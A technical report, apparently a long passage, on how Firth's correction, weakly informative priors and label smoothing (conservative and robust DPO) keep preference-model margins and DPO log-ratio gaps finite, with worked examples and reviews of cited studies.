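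The correction is more useful in models with fewer coefficients than observations, such as a Bradley-Terry ranking of a few dozen language models or sports teams. Kosmidis and Firth rank basketball teams from the results of 262 games. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. Without the correction, R gave the team a score of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845, and printed no warning. With the correction, every team has a finite score and a finite standard error.

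Firth's correction also weakens the condition for finite scores. Ford's condition requires a path of wins from every item to every other, while Firth's correction only requires comparisons that link all the items, whoever won. In the earlier example with four responses, where a single label linked a and b to c and d, the corrected probability that a or b beats c or d is 0.75 instead of 1, because that label has a leverage of 1. Without that label, we could not compare the two groups even with the correction.

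The correction is also feasible for a reward model that trains only a final linear layer. In the earlier example with 4,096 features, the average leverage is 0.064, which corresponds to a smoothing rate of about 0.03. The information matrix has fewer than 17 million entries, so an ordinary computer can handle it. Label noise probably keeps the estimates finite at this size even without the correction, so the correction mainly reduces bias. Kosmidis and Firth cite experiments in which it did markedly better than maximum likelihood when the number of coefficients was a sizeable fraction of the number of observations.

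The correction remains less practical for DPO even when only the final layer is trained. A language model's output layer has a weight for each combination of feature and vocabulary token. With 4,096 features and 32,000 tokens, that is 131 million weights, which is still about 2,000 for every preference pair.

### Predictions that move toward one half

The determinant of the information matrix is largest when every modelled probability is one half, so the correction pulls predictions towards one half. Puhr and colleagues show that this inflates the predicted probabilities of rare events. In one simulation setting, with 500 observations, ten unrelated predictors and an event rate of 5%, the average predicted probability was 19.4% too high. The leverages add up to 11, one for each predictor and one for the intercept, so the artificial data contain 5.5 events and 5.5 non-events. Adding these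 to the expected 25 events in 500 observations gives 30.5 events in 511, or 5.97%, which accounts for the whole error.

Puhr and colleagues propose two repairs. One keeps the corrected coefficients but re-estimates the intercept so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. The other adds a predictor that marks the artificial observations, which lets the model fit their higher event rate separately. Both removed the error in the average prediction and made individual predictions more accurate. A weaker penalty, with a = 0.1, reduced the error to 4% in the setting above.

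Preference data don't have this problem, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, so neither outcome is rare and there is no intercept to re-estimate. The correction pulls each pair's probability toward one half, but with only one label per pair, the pull may be too weak. If 80% of people agree with the majority on every pair, a second annotator agrees with the first only 68% of the time. The corrected model predicts 75%, which is still too confident.

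### Estimates that contradict the separation

Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, raises a more serious objection: the corrected coefficient can have the opposite sign from the pattern in the data. In data on pairs of countries, there were 62 wars in 454,814 observations where at least one country lacked nuclear weapons, and none in 805 where both had them. Adding half an observation to each cell gives war rates of 0.00014 and 0.00062. Nuclear pairs now appear 4.5 times as likely to go to war, although they never did. (Beiser-McGrath gives a factor of six, from rounded rates.)

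The reversal can even be statistically significant. In data on economic sanctions, no war occurred in the 26 observations where sanctions began, while 32 wars occurred in the other 368,513. The corrected coefficient for sanctions is 5.37, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 7.37. At the overall rate, the expected number of wars in 26 observations is about 0.002, so the absence of wars is almost no evidence about the effect of sanctions. The correction adds half an observation, which is more than 200 times the expected number of wars and determines the result.

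Beiser-McGrath recommends independent priors centred on zero for each coefficient, which keep the estimate on the same side of zero as the separation, but concedes that the sign reversal can return if one writes the model without an intercept and gives each group its own coefficient.

That second form is closer to preference data, where each pair has its own margin. The corrected margin of a unanimous pair is always positive in the one-pair example, as it is for every pair in the large-model case, so the correction does not reverse a recorded preference. It can, however, reverse the order of two pairs' margins. If 990 of 1,000 annotators prefer the first response in one pair, and a single annotator has labelled another, maximum likelihood gives margins of 4.6 and infinity, while the corrected margins are 4.5 and 1.1. The reversal is an improvement here, because one label is much weaker evidence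 of a strong preference than 990 votes out of 1,000.

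## What do weakly informative priors add?

Firth's correction takes its penalty from the predictors and does not account for how large an effect could plausibly be. A weakly informative prior adds that knowledge as a probability distribution over the coefficients, which makes absurdly large values unlikely and leaves the choice among ordinary values to the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior density to give the posterior distribution. The posterior mode, the highest point of this distribution, minimizes the logistic loss minus the log prior density, so the prior also works as a penalty.

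### The Cauchy prior with scale 2.5

In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) base their prior on the observation that a single predictor rarely changes the log-odds by as much as 5, which would move a probability from 0.01 to 0.50 or from 0.50 to 0.99. To put predictors on a common scale, they center the binary ones, keeping the two values 1 apart, and rescale the others to a standard deviation of 0.5. They then give each coefficient an independent Cauchy prior with center 0 and scale 2.5, except the intercept, which gets a scale of 10 because some outcomes are very rare.

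The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. With a scale of 2.5, it puts half its probability between −2.5 and 2.5, but 30% beyond ±5 and 16% beyond ±10. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 puts only 5% beyond ±5. Gelman and colleagues wanted heavy tails to allow for an occasional very large coefficient.

The Cauchy prior's scale comes from the likelihood of half a success and half a failure, which closely resembles a bell curve of scale 2.5 with lighter tails than the Cauchy. In the one-pair example, Firth's correction adds exactly this half success and half failure, so the Cauchy prior is roughly Firth's penalty with heavier tails.

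In one application, a model of which HIV patients received a certain treatment, maximum likelihood gave a separating predictor a coefficient of −20.99 with a standard error of 889. The prior changed this to −6.74 with a standard error of 1.22. The prior also matters in small samples without separation. In an experiment with 20 animals and four doses of a toxin, it lowered the coefficient for dose from 10.2 to 5.4.

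Gelman and colleagues also compared priors on 45 public data sets, repeatedly fitting each model to four fifths of the data and testing its predictions on the rest. Maximum likelihood did badly, and would have done worse if R had not stopped after a fixed number of iterations. Firth's correction also did badly, which they attribute to the fact that it does not account for large effects being rare. A Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.75 had the lowest average error, but they recommend a scale of 2.5 because they think a default prior should contain less information than the analyst has.

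The best scale for the prior varied between data sets. It was 0.8 for one on spam and 2.8 for one on chess endgames. In a later blog post, Gelman (2014) conceded that the recommended prior "really is too weak in general" and reported a gradual move to stronger ones.

### Priors as extra labels

That post was a reply to Sander Greenland and Mohammad Ali Mansournia, who proposed log-F priors as a better default. Using a log-F(d, d) prior is equivalent to adding d imaginary observations, half successes and half failures. (Its inventors write m for d, but this report uses m for the margin.) *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* explains that d = 0 gives maximum likelihood, and d = 1 gives Firth's correction in models with one parameter, such as a matched case-control study with a single exposure. Larger values of d shrink the estimate further.

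An analyst can choose d in a log-F(d,d) prior by deciding which odds ratios are plausible. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* (Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues, 2023) reports that log-F(1,1) puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/648 and 648, and log-F(2,2) on those between 1/39 and 39. In the paper's simulations with 5 to 20 expected events, Firth's correction left considerable bias. The log-F priors reduced that bias when the exposure had an effect, but another family of priors did better when the exposure had no effect.

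Greenland and Mansournia advise against a prior on the intercept. Gelman objects that the estimate is then degenerate if every outcome in the data is a success. Gelman adds that nobody would fit such data on purpose, but it can turn up in subsets. The one-pair example is such a case because its only parameter behaves like an intercept and every label is a success.

With n unanimous labels, the log-F(d, d) prior gives a margin of log(1 + 2n/d). For a normal prior with standard deviation s, the margin solves

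n/(1 + exp(m)) = m/s²,

and for a Cauchy prior with scale s the right side becomes 2m/(s² + m²). The resulting margins are:

| Prior on the margin | 1 label | 10 labels | 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, s = 2.5 | 1.32 | 2.99 | 4.85 |
| Log-F(1,1), same as Firth | 1.10 | 3.04 | 5.30 |
| Cauchy, s = 2.5 | 0.98 | 3.21 | 5.84 |
| Log-F(2,2) | 0.69 | 2.40 | 4.62 |

At β = 0.1, the normal prior allows log-ratio gaps of 13.2, 29.9 and 48.5.

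The order in the first column follows from the curvature of each penalty near zero. A real label adds a curvature of 0.25 there. The normal prior adds 0.16, equivalent to 0.64 of a label, while the Cauchy prior is equivalent to 1.28 labels and log-F(2,2) to two. The Cauchy prior therefore pulls harder than the normal one at small margins, but it pulls more weakly beyond m = 2.5. In a lupus study with 55 observations, *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (2014) found that this Cauchy prior was worth about 2 to 6 data points, which is small relative to 55 observations but large relative to the single label on a preference pair.

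The prior enters the equation once, however many labels there are, so its pull weakens relative to the data as labels are added. Under the normal prior, the pull per label is 0.21 with one label, 0.048 with ten and 0.0078 with a hundred. If the labels conflict, the prior soon has little effect. It lowers the margin from 2.20 to 1.90 with nine votes out of ten, but only from 2.197 to 2.193 with 900 out of 1,000.

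Unanimous labels are different because the data alone don't determine a finite margin. Doubling s from 2.5 to 5 raises the margin by 0.97 with one label and by 1.18 with a hundred. With a hundred labels, the fitted probability rises only from 0.992 to 0.998, so a statistician who just wants to predict votes can ignore the choice of s. The choice still matters for DPO, because at β = 0.1 the extra 1.18 adds about 12 to the log-ratio gap.

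### How far the conclusions depend on the prior

This dependence on the prior is general. Rainey's *Technical Appendix for "Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models"* (2016) proves that, for large values of a separating coefficient, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density. The likelihood levels off as the coefficient grows, so it is almost the same for a large coefficient as for a larger one.

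With one label and a symmetric prior, the posterior density of the margin is exactly 2σ(m) times the prior density, and this factor is nearly 2 in the upper tail. The upper end of a 95% posterior interval is then 4.4 under the log-F(2,2) prior, 5.6 under the normal prior and 64 under the Cauchy prior. The modes differ by less than 0.7, so reporting only the mode hides most of the difference between the priors.

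*Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (Rainey, 2016) argues that the Jeffreys prior behind Firth's correction often supplies too much information, giving smaller estimates and narrower intervals than even highly skeptical priors. Gelman and colleagues found that it supplies too little. Both can be right, because the prior's strength isn't fixed. Gelman points out that the Jeffreys prior changes every time one adds a predictor. Rainey recommends working out what a prior implies for quantities the researcher can judge directly.

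Under separation, the Cauchy prior can also leave a coefficient without a posterior mean, which many analysts report instead of the mode. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015), in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression*, call a predictor a solitary separator if it separates the data by itself with a cutoff at zero. They prove that under independent Cauchy priors, a coefficient has a posterior mean if and only if its predictor is not a solitary separator.

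Under the Cauchy prior, the margin m in the one-pair example has no posterior mean. For large m the likelihood is close to 1, so the posterior density falls like the prior, as 1/m². The mean is the integral of m times this density. That product falls only like 1/m, so the integral diverges. Under the normal prior with s = 2.5, the mean after one label is 1.64. The posterior mean exists under any normal prior, or any t prior with more than one degree of freedom, because the prior has a mean and the likelihood never exceeds 1. In a simulation with 30 observations and a solitary separator, Ghosh and colleagues drew a million posterior samples under the Cauchy prior, and the running average still diverged.

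Centering the predictors often removes solitary separators in ordinary regression, because it moves the cutoff away from zero. This does not work for preference data, where the predictors are differences between winner and loser, because subtracting their mean would bring back the intercept that the model has to omit. If the preferred response is the longer one in every pair, length is a solitary separator. This does not affect training that only computes a mode, but it would affect a method that averages over many plausible reward models.

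### Weight decay as a prior on the parameters

In a neural network, the nearest equivalent of a normal prior is a ridge penalty on the distance between the trained and reference parameters, (λ/2)|θ − θ_ref|². In the linear approximation, this penalty gives the margin of a single pair a normal prior with variance s² = k/λ, where k is the squared length of the pair's gradient feature. The loss then has a minimum at finite parameters on any data. But a pair with a longer gradient feature gets a wider prior, whatever its labels. Because k is proportional to β², the implied prior on the gap h does not depend on β.

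The ridge penalty also avoids a defect of Firth's correction, whose margins for two identical pairs fall from 1.61 to 1.10 if the pairs differ even slightly. Suppose two pairs have features of equal length, and c is the cosine of the angle between them. The ridge margin of each solves

m = s²(1 + c)/(1 + exp(m)).

With s = 2.5, this gives 1.32 for perpendicular features and 1.79 for identical ones, and it is still 1.79 at c = 0.99. When two pairs have nearly the same features, each therefore adds to the evidence for the other, even in a model with far more parameters than pairs.

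Standard weight decay is a poor substitute for this penalty. It multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each step, which pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the reference policy, and it has very little effect in a short run. Fisch and colleagues trained their policies for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Over that run, a decay coefficient of 0.1 would shrink each weight by 0.1%. A weight of 0.02 would move by 0.00002, whereas Adam could move it by up to about 0.01 if its gradient kept the same sign. In runs like this, the number of steps limits the margins far more than weight decay does.

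The default prior for regression coefficients does not transfer directly to large models either, because a prior that is weakly informative for each coefficient can imply implausibly large margins. With p independent predictors of standard deviation 0.5, each with a normal prior of s = 2.5 on its coefficient, the margin has a prior standard deviation of 1.25√p. For a reward model with 4,096 features this is 80, which puts nearly every preference probability close to 0 or 1 before the model is fitted to any data.

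### Penalties on rewards and margins

Penalizing the margin directly avoids this problem. Adding λm² to the loss on each pair gives its margin m a normal prior with s² = 1/(2λ), so λ = 0.08 corresponds to s = 2.5. In an explicit reward model, m is the difference between the two rewards, and in DPO it is βh. The equation for the one-pair example is the same in both cases. The penalty must apply to the difference, because a penalty on the sum of the two rewards only fixes their level and leaves the margin infinite.

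Fisch and colleagues propose adding another term to the DPO loss, γ KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This divergence is the average of log(π_ref/π_θ) over responses drawn from the reference policy. It becomes infinite if the trained policy gives zero probability to any response the reference could generate, so it rules out the infinite gaps of plain DPO.

The gap that the penalty allows depends on the reference probabilities. With β = γ = 0.1 and one unanimous label, the best gap is 2.65 if the prompt has only two possible responses and the reference gives each a probability of one half. If the rejected response is instead a long text with a reference log-probability of −51, as in the earlier example, and every response has its own parameter, the best margin is about 51 and the gap about 510. The gap is so large because the penalty weights each response by its reference probability, and e⁻⁵¹ is almost zero.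 In a real model, shared parameters may make the penalty more effective, since lowering the probability of one long text also changes the probabilities of others.

### Are explicit reward models protected by underfitting?

The two-stage method may not need such additions if, as Azar and colleagues argue, its reward model underfits and so gives the second stage only finite rewards.

Finite rewards prevent a large gap between the policy's log-ratios only if the difference R between the rewards is small. DPO with a margin of 5 gives a log-ratio gap of 5/β, and so does the two-stage method with R = 5 if its second stage reaches the optimum. If all the reward model's weights are trainable, the data are probably separated for it too, so its advantage over DPO must come from stronger regularization or less training.

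The evidence for this is thin. Azar and colleagues cite one paper, by Christiano and colleagues (2017), for the observation that regularizing the reward function was important in practice. Its experiments used Atari games and simulated robots, not language models. Fisch and colleagues correctly note that any real-valued reward model gives probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, but a finite reward can still be very large. They also cite two studies in which explicit reward models were more accurate and generalized better than DPO's implicit reward. These results support using an explicit reward model, but smaller margins may not be the reason it generalized better.

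Reward models also don't always get less training than policies. In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, the reward models trained for 3,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 6.4 passes through the 30,000 training pairs, compared with 5.3 passes for the policies. A direct test would train both kinds of model on the same pairs and compare the margins. Until someone does this, underfitting is a plausible explanation of the two-stage method's robustness, and developers who want that protection would do better to add an explicit penalty.

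### Choosing the scale from annotator agreement

One way to set the prior's scale is to choose a range that should contain 95% of the true values. *Solutions to problems of nonexistence of parameter estimates and sparse data bias* uses a range from 1/1000 to 1000 for ratios between event rates, which gives a normal prior with a standard deviation of log(1000)/1.96 = 3.52. For preferences, one might assume that annotators rarely split more unevenly than 99 to 1, which gives s = log(99)/1.96 = 2.34.

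We can check such guesses against how often annotators agree. If a fraction p of people prefer the first response, two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability averages about 73% under a normal prior with s = 2.34. The human agreement reported for UltraFeedback is only 59–68%, so the seemingly cautious range implies too many strong preferences.

Log-F priors make the calculation simple. Under log-F(d, d), the expected agreement is A = (1 + d/2)/(1 + d). This is also the fitted probability for a pair with a single label, so the model gives the recorded preference exactly the probability that a second annotator would confirm it. Solving for d gives

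d = (1 − A)/(A − ½).

| Agreement A | d | Margin, 1 label | Gap at β = 0.1 | Margin, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 4.6 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 1.68 |
| 68% | 1.8 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 2.51 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.10 | 11.0 | 3.04 |

Firth's correction corresponds to the last row. If the UltraFeedback figures describe two independent labels on the same pair, it is too weak for such data, and log-F(2,2) is close to right at the upper end of the range, 68% agreement. The corresponding normal priors have s of about 1.0 for 59% agreement and 1.8 for 68%.

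A single agreement rate fixes the scale of the prior but not its shape. At 68% agreement, every pair might have a true preference probability p of 0.8, or some pairs might be near-certain and others close to a coin toss. Three labels per pair are not enough to distinguish these cases, because the probability that all three agree is 1 − 3p(1 − p), and the agreement rate for two labels already fixes the average of p(1 − p). With four labels, the probability that all agree is 41% in the first case and 42% under the log-F prior, so distinguishing them would take several thousand pairs. The shape makes little difference with one label per pair, but ten unanimous labels should leave the margin at 1.39 in the first case and raise it to 2.51 under the log-F prior.

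## Does label smoothing keep the log-ratios finite?

Label smoothing is the easiest statistical remedy to apply to a language model because it changes only the loss. The usual version keeps every log-ratio gap finite, but a variant called robust DPO, which uses the same parameter ε, makes the gaps diverge faster than under plain DPO.

### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, a coauthor of the original DPO paper, proposed the usual version in a 2023 note and called it conservative DPO. It treats each label as wrong with probability ε, so the recorded preference gets a weight of 1 − ε and the opposite preference a weight of ε:

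(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−m)) + ε log(1 + exp(m)).

Since log(1 + exp(m)) equals log(1 + exp(−m)) + m, the loss is also

log(1 + exp(−m)) + εm,

which is the DPO loss plus a linear penalty on the margin. Its slope is ε − σ(−m), so the minimum is where σ(−m) = ε, at

m = log((1 − ε)/ε).

For ε = 0.1, this target is 2.20. Training raises margins below the target and lowers those above it. At m = 5, plain DPO still pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.0067, while conservative DPO pushes it down with a strength of 0.093.

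The argument extends to any set of pairs. The smoothed loss on a pair goes to infinity as its margin goes to plus or minus infinity, so the total loss cannot keep falling along any direction in parameter space. Label smoothing in effect includes every pair with both labels, as the enlarged data set behind Firth's correction does, and such data always overlap.

| Smoothing rate ε | Target margin | Gap at β = 0.1 | Gap at β = 0.5 |
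|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

The strength parameter β again controls how far the policy moves. The target is also low enough for plain DPO to exceed it in practice. The translation model that Chen and colleagues trained this way reached an average margin of 8.2 at β = 0.1.

A finite gap can still be large. In the bag-of-words example, the preferred response's probability had already fallen from 0.0016 to 0.0000003 when the gap reached 10, and label smoothing with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1 allows a gap of 22. Conservative DPO limits the gap but, like plain DPO, doesn't determine how high or low the two probabilities are.

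### The same target for one label or a hundred

In the one-pair example, n unanimous labels multiply the smoothed loss by n, which doesn't change where its minimum lies. At ε = 0.1, the margin is 2.20 whether there are one, ten or a hundred labels. Under Firth's correction, it would be 1.10 with one label, 3.04 with ten and 5.30 with a hundred.

Smoothing adds imaginary labels in proportion to the real ones, whereas a prior adds a fixed number. At ε = 0.1, a pair with one label gets the same margin as under a log-F(d, d) prior with d = 0.25, which is weaker than any of the priors compared earlier. For a pair with a hundred unanimous labels, the equivalent d is 25, which is far too strong.

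Label smoothing's effect on conflicting labels doesn't shrink with more data either. If a fraction q of the labels favour the first response, the smoothed loss is smallest at a probability of q + (1 − 2q)ε. With nine votes out of ten and ε = 0.1, that probability is 0.82, which gives a margin of 1.52 instead of 2.20. The margin is the same with 900 votes out of 1,000.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so this rigidity matters less than it would in ordinary statistics. But if the pairs' gradient features are linearly independent, the model can reach the target on every pair at once, and an obvious preference then ends with the same margin as a near-tie.

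As with the log-F priors, one can choose ε so that the fitted probability of a recorded preference, 1 − ε, matches the rate at which annotators agree. The 59–68% agreement reported for UltraFeedback gives ε between 0.32 and 0.41, much larger than the 0.1 that *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) used for conservative DPO on dialogue data.

Conservative DPO was motivated by label noise, but it does not undo the effect of wrong labels. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *ROPO* that if labels flip at random with probability η, the optimum of plain DPO moves from the true preference p to p + (1 − 2p)η. Smoothing causes the same shift, so conservative DPO on noisy data shifts the optimum twice. If everyone prefers the first response but 20% of the labels are flipped, plain DPO with many labels settles at 0.80, and smoothing at ε = 0.1 lowers this to 0.74.

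### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues set out to remove this shift. They wanted a loss whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the clean labels, and found that it requires subtracting the opposite label's loss where conservative DPO adds it:

[(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−m)) − ε log(1 + exp(m))] / (1 − 2ε).

The same substitution as before turns this into

log(1 + exp(−m)) − am, with a = ε/(1 − 2ε).

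To check that this loss is unbiased, suppose the clean label gives a margin of m. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct and the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)) − am. Otherwise the margin changes sign and the loss is log(1 + exp(m)) + am. The average is log(1 + exp(−m)) + εm − a(1 − 2ε)m. The last two terms cancel, leaving the logistic loss on the clean label.

On separated data the subtracted term has a drastic effect. The plain DPO loss at least levels off at zero, but the robust loss keeps falling in proportion to m and has no lower bound. Chowdhury and colleagues give the gradient weight as σ(−m) + a, which never drops below a. For a single pair in the linear approximation, with ε = 0.1 for both modified losses, the margins grow as follows:

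| kt | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.64 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 2.20 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 2.20 | 127 |

These figures are for gradient flow. Under Adam, plain DPO's margin also grows almost linearly at first, so robust DPO's margin exceeds it by less.

Robust DPO can diverge even when the labels conflict. Suppose 95 of 100 annotators prefer the first response. Plain DPO converges to a margin of log 19 ≈ 2.94. With ε = 0.1, robust DPO's margin grows without bound, because if a tenth of all labels were flipped, even a unanimous preference would produce only about 90 votes. Overestimating the flip rate can cause divergence for the same reason. If 90% of people prefer a response and 10% of labels are flipped, about 82% of the recorded labels favour it. Robust DPO recovers the 90% with ε = 0.1, but its margin is infinite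 with ε = 0.2.

Chowdhury and colleagues do prove an error bound for their method. For log-linear policies it is proportional to

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs, so matching the accuracy of plain DPO on clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The proof restricts the parameters to a bounded region, which rules out divergence by assumption. It also says nothing useful about large language models, such as the earlier example with about 110,000 parameters per pair.

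The shared parameter can easily cause mistakes in software. In version 0.9.4 of Hugging Face's training library, *DPO Trainer* used the setting `label_smoothing` for conservative DPO by default and for robust DPO if the user selected that loss. The newer documentation describes the setting only for robust DPO and one other method, EXO. Code published by PyTorch uses the same name for the conservative loss. A developer who sets it to 0.1 to limit the margins should check which formula the program applies.

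### Why robust DPO can still do well

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on IMDb film reviews. GPT-2 Large, already fine-tuned on such reviews, wrote four continuations of each review's first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive they were. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, labelled the more positive continuation as preferred, and then flipped each label with probability 0.4. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each. The table gives the average sentiment score of the trained models' texts.

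| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO, 40% flipped | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO, 40% flipped | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO, 40% flipped | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A simplified version of the task explains most of this ranking. Suppose positive sentiment decides every clean label, and the policy can choose only one common margin m in its favour. With 40% of the labels flipped, plain DPO stops where the modelled preference is 60%, at m = 0.41. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.4 lowers these values to 52% and m = 0.08. Under robust DPO, the constant terms from correct and flipped labels leave a surplus that exactly offsets the noise, so the margin grows as if all the labels were clean.

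In this experiment an unlimited margin is correct, because the classifier's scores determine the clean labels. The score cannot exceed 1, and it doesn't penalize a policy for moving far from the reference as long as the text stays positive. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a method can recover a preference from noisy labels, but not of whether it keeps log-ratios from growing too large.

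Robust DPO also spreads the gradient more evenly across pairs. Under plain DPO, the weight σ(−m) can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so pairs the model already fits contribute little, and the pairs it gets wrong, many of them mislabelled, dominate. Under robust DPO, the weight lies between a and 1 + a, and the largest possible weight is (1 − ε)/ε times the smallest, or 1.5 times at ε = 0.4. Training then stays close to a plain average over all the pairs, in which the flipped labels partly cancel. This helps only if the pairs have something in common and training stops before the model learns them individually. The IMDb run made only 1.6 passes through its data.

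Smoothing did better in the two-stage method, where Chowdhury and colleagues trained a reward model on the same noisy data and then optimized the policy against it. The average score was 0.78 with the plain logistic loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust one. This may be because the second stage can still push the policy far towards responses with only slightly higher rewards, so shrinking the margins does less harm.

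On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the researchers added no noise. They tried four values of ε for robust DPO, found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs, and used the same value for conservative DPO. They then measured how much training improved each model's win rate against the preferred responses in the data:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
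| Conservative DPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

This comparison favours robust DPO, the only method whose ε the researchers tuned. The ranking also follows the size of the gradient weights at the start of training, which are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.625. Win rates alone cannot show whether robust DPO won by correcting wrong labels or because its gradient weights were larger.

### Correcting labels without bounding the margin

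The robust loss is one way to correct for random flips. Another is to write down the exact probability of each recorded label, which Chowdhury and colleagues do before deriving the two losses above. If a label flips with probability ε, the model records a preference with probability (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m), and the loss is

−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)).

The conservative loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. The difference matters on separated data, where the exact loss keeps falling towards −log(1 − ε) as m grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. Allowing for label errors limits the probability of the recorded label to 1 − ε but does not limit the margin.

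The exact loss is still useful for noisy data because it gives little weight to a label that looks wrong. When the margin strongly contradicts the label, at m = −5, plain DPO gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.99, and the exact loss with ε = 0.1 gives it 0.05.

A label is more likely to be wrong when the annotator is careless or the two responses are similar, so recent methods estimate the probability of error for each label. Some predict a separate flip rate for each pair from its features. As long as every rate stays below one half, the loss on each pair still decreases as m grows, so the margins still diverge on separated data.

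*RE-PO* uses expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and refitting the model with those probabilities as weights. For the flip model above, with a known ε and one free margin, each round gives

new m = old m + log((1 − ε)/ε).

Starting from m = 0 with ε = 0.1, the margin reaches 2.20 after the first round, which is where conservative DPO would stop. It reaches 4.39 after the second round and 6.59 after the third. A higher margin raises the label's estimated reliability, which raises the margin in the next round. Stopping after one round would bound the gap, but repeating the procedure until it converges would not.

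Liang and colleagues add a term equal to σ(−m) and prove that random flips at any rate below one half leave this term's optimum unchanged. But that optimum assigns a probability of 1 to whichever response the majority prefers, so a 51% preference gets an infinite margin even with unlimited data, whereas plain DPO would give it a margin of 0.04.

Bounding the margin doesn't correct a wrong label. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct an example with three possible responses where a bad response appears in only one comparison and wins it by chance. They limit each response's parameter to between 0 and 1, so no gap can diverge. DPO still has at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 in average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Conservative DPO would keep the margin on such a pair small, but the margin would still favour the wrong response.

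### Smoothing according to confidence

A single rate ε treats clear preferences and near-ties alike. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, ask which rate would bring the gradient from one label closest to the average gradient over many annotators. Without smoothing, the gradient is correct on average but varies with the label. At a rate of one half it doesn't vary, because the label has no effect. If a fraction p of people prefer the first response, the rate that minimizes the expected squared error is 2p(1 − p), the probability that two annotators disagree. The rate that most often makes the gradient exactly right is the smaller of p and 1 − p. At p = 0.8 the two rules give 0.32 and 0.2.

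Nobody knows p for a pair with one label, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by grouping pairs according to the model's confidence in its predictions. They set each group's smoothing rate to the share of recorded labels that differ from those predictions. A prior rate, with an adjustable weight, stabilizes the estimate early on. The calculation adds almost no computation because training already produces the predictions.

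They show that, with unlimited data, the fitted probability for a pair with p above one half is p² + (1 − p)², the rate at which two annotators would agree. A true preference of 0.8 becomes 0.68, with a margin of 0.75, and one of 0.9 becomes 0.82. The margin is infinite only when p = 1.

This guarantee doesn't carry over to repeated training on the same pairs. During the first pass, the model predicts each label before training on that pair, so the contradictions measure its errors on unseen pairs. From the second pass on, a model that can separate the data contradicts fewer and fewer labels, and the smoothing rate falls too. Suppose a group starts with a prior rate of 0.1 that counts as 100 pairs, and no label contradicts the model afterwards. After 900 pairs, the rate is 0.01 and the target margin is 4.6. After 9,900 pairs, the rate is 0.001 and the target margin is 6.9. The margin grows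 with the logarithm of training time, as in plain DPO. Measuring the contradictions on held-out pairs would avoid the problem.

Huang and colleagues tested the two formulas on simulated logistic regressions with up to 500 coefficients and 1,000 observations, a size at which the labels are probably separable. The second formula had a lower average test loss than both maximum likelihood and the first formula. But the simulation supplied the true value of p for every observation, so it shows the benefit of ideal smoothing rates rather than estimated ones. Huang and colleagues describe the full method's results on language models with 7 and 15 billion parameters as competitive with DPO at a constant smoothing rate.

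*DPO-PRO* also adjusts to the strength of each preference. It optimizes for the worst case among plausible preference probabilities, which is equivalent to penalizing overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. Its benefit therefore depends on data that show which preferences are weak, such as several votes or a graded score, because a single hard label does not show this.

### Labels that change during training

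Smoothing can also happen gradually. Iterative data smoothing, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed in 2024 for reward models, replaces hard labels with soft ones to reduce overfitting. Rashidinejad and Tian's POWER-DL updates the labels during DPO-style training to shrink the gradients of untrustworthy pairs.

The simplest rule of this kind has a close connection to the ridge penalty. Let each pair start with a label of y_i = 1, and let the label drift towards the model's current prediction σ(m_i) at a rate λ. In the linear approximation, the parameters move along the pair's gradient feature Φ_i at speed y_i − σ(m_i), while the label falls at λ times that speed. The total movement along Φ_i is therefore always (1 − y_i)/λ. Substituting this into the equation for the parameters gives

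dθ/dt = Σ σ(−m_i) Φ_i − λ(θ − θ_ref).

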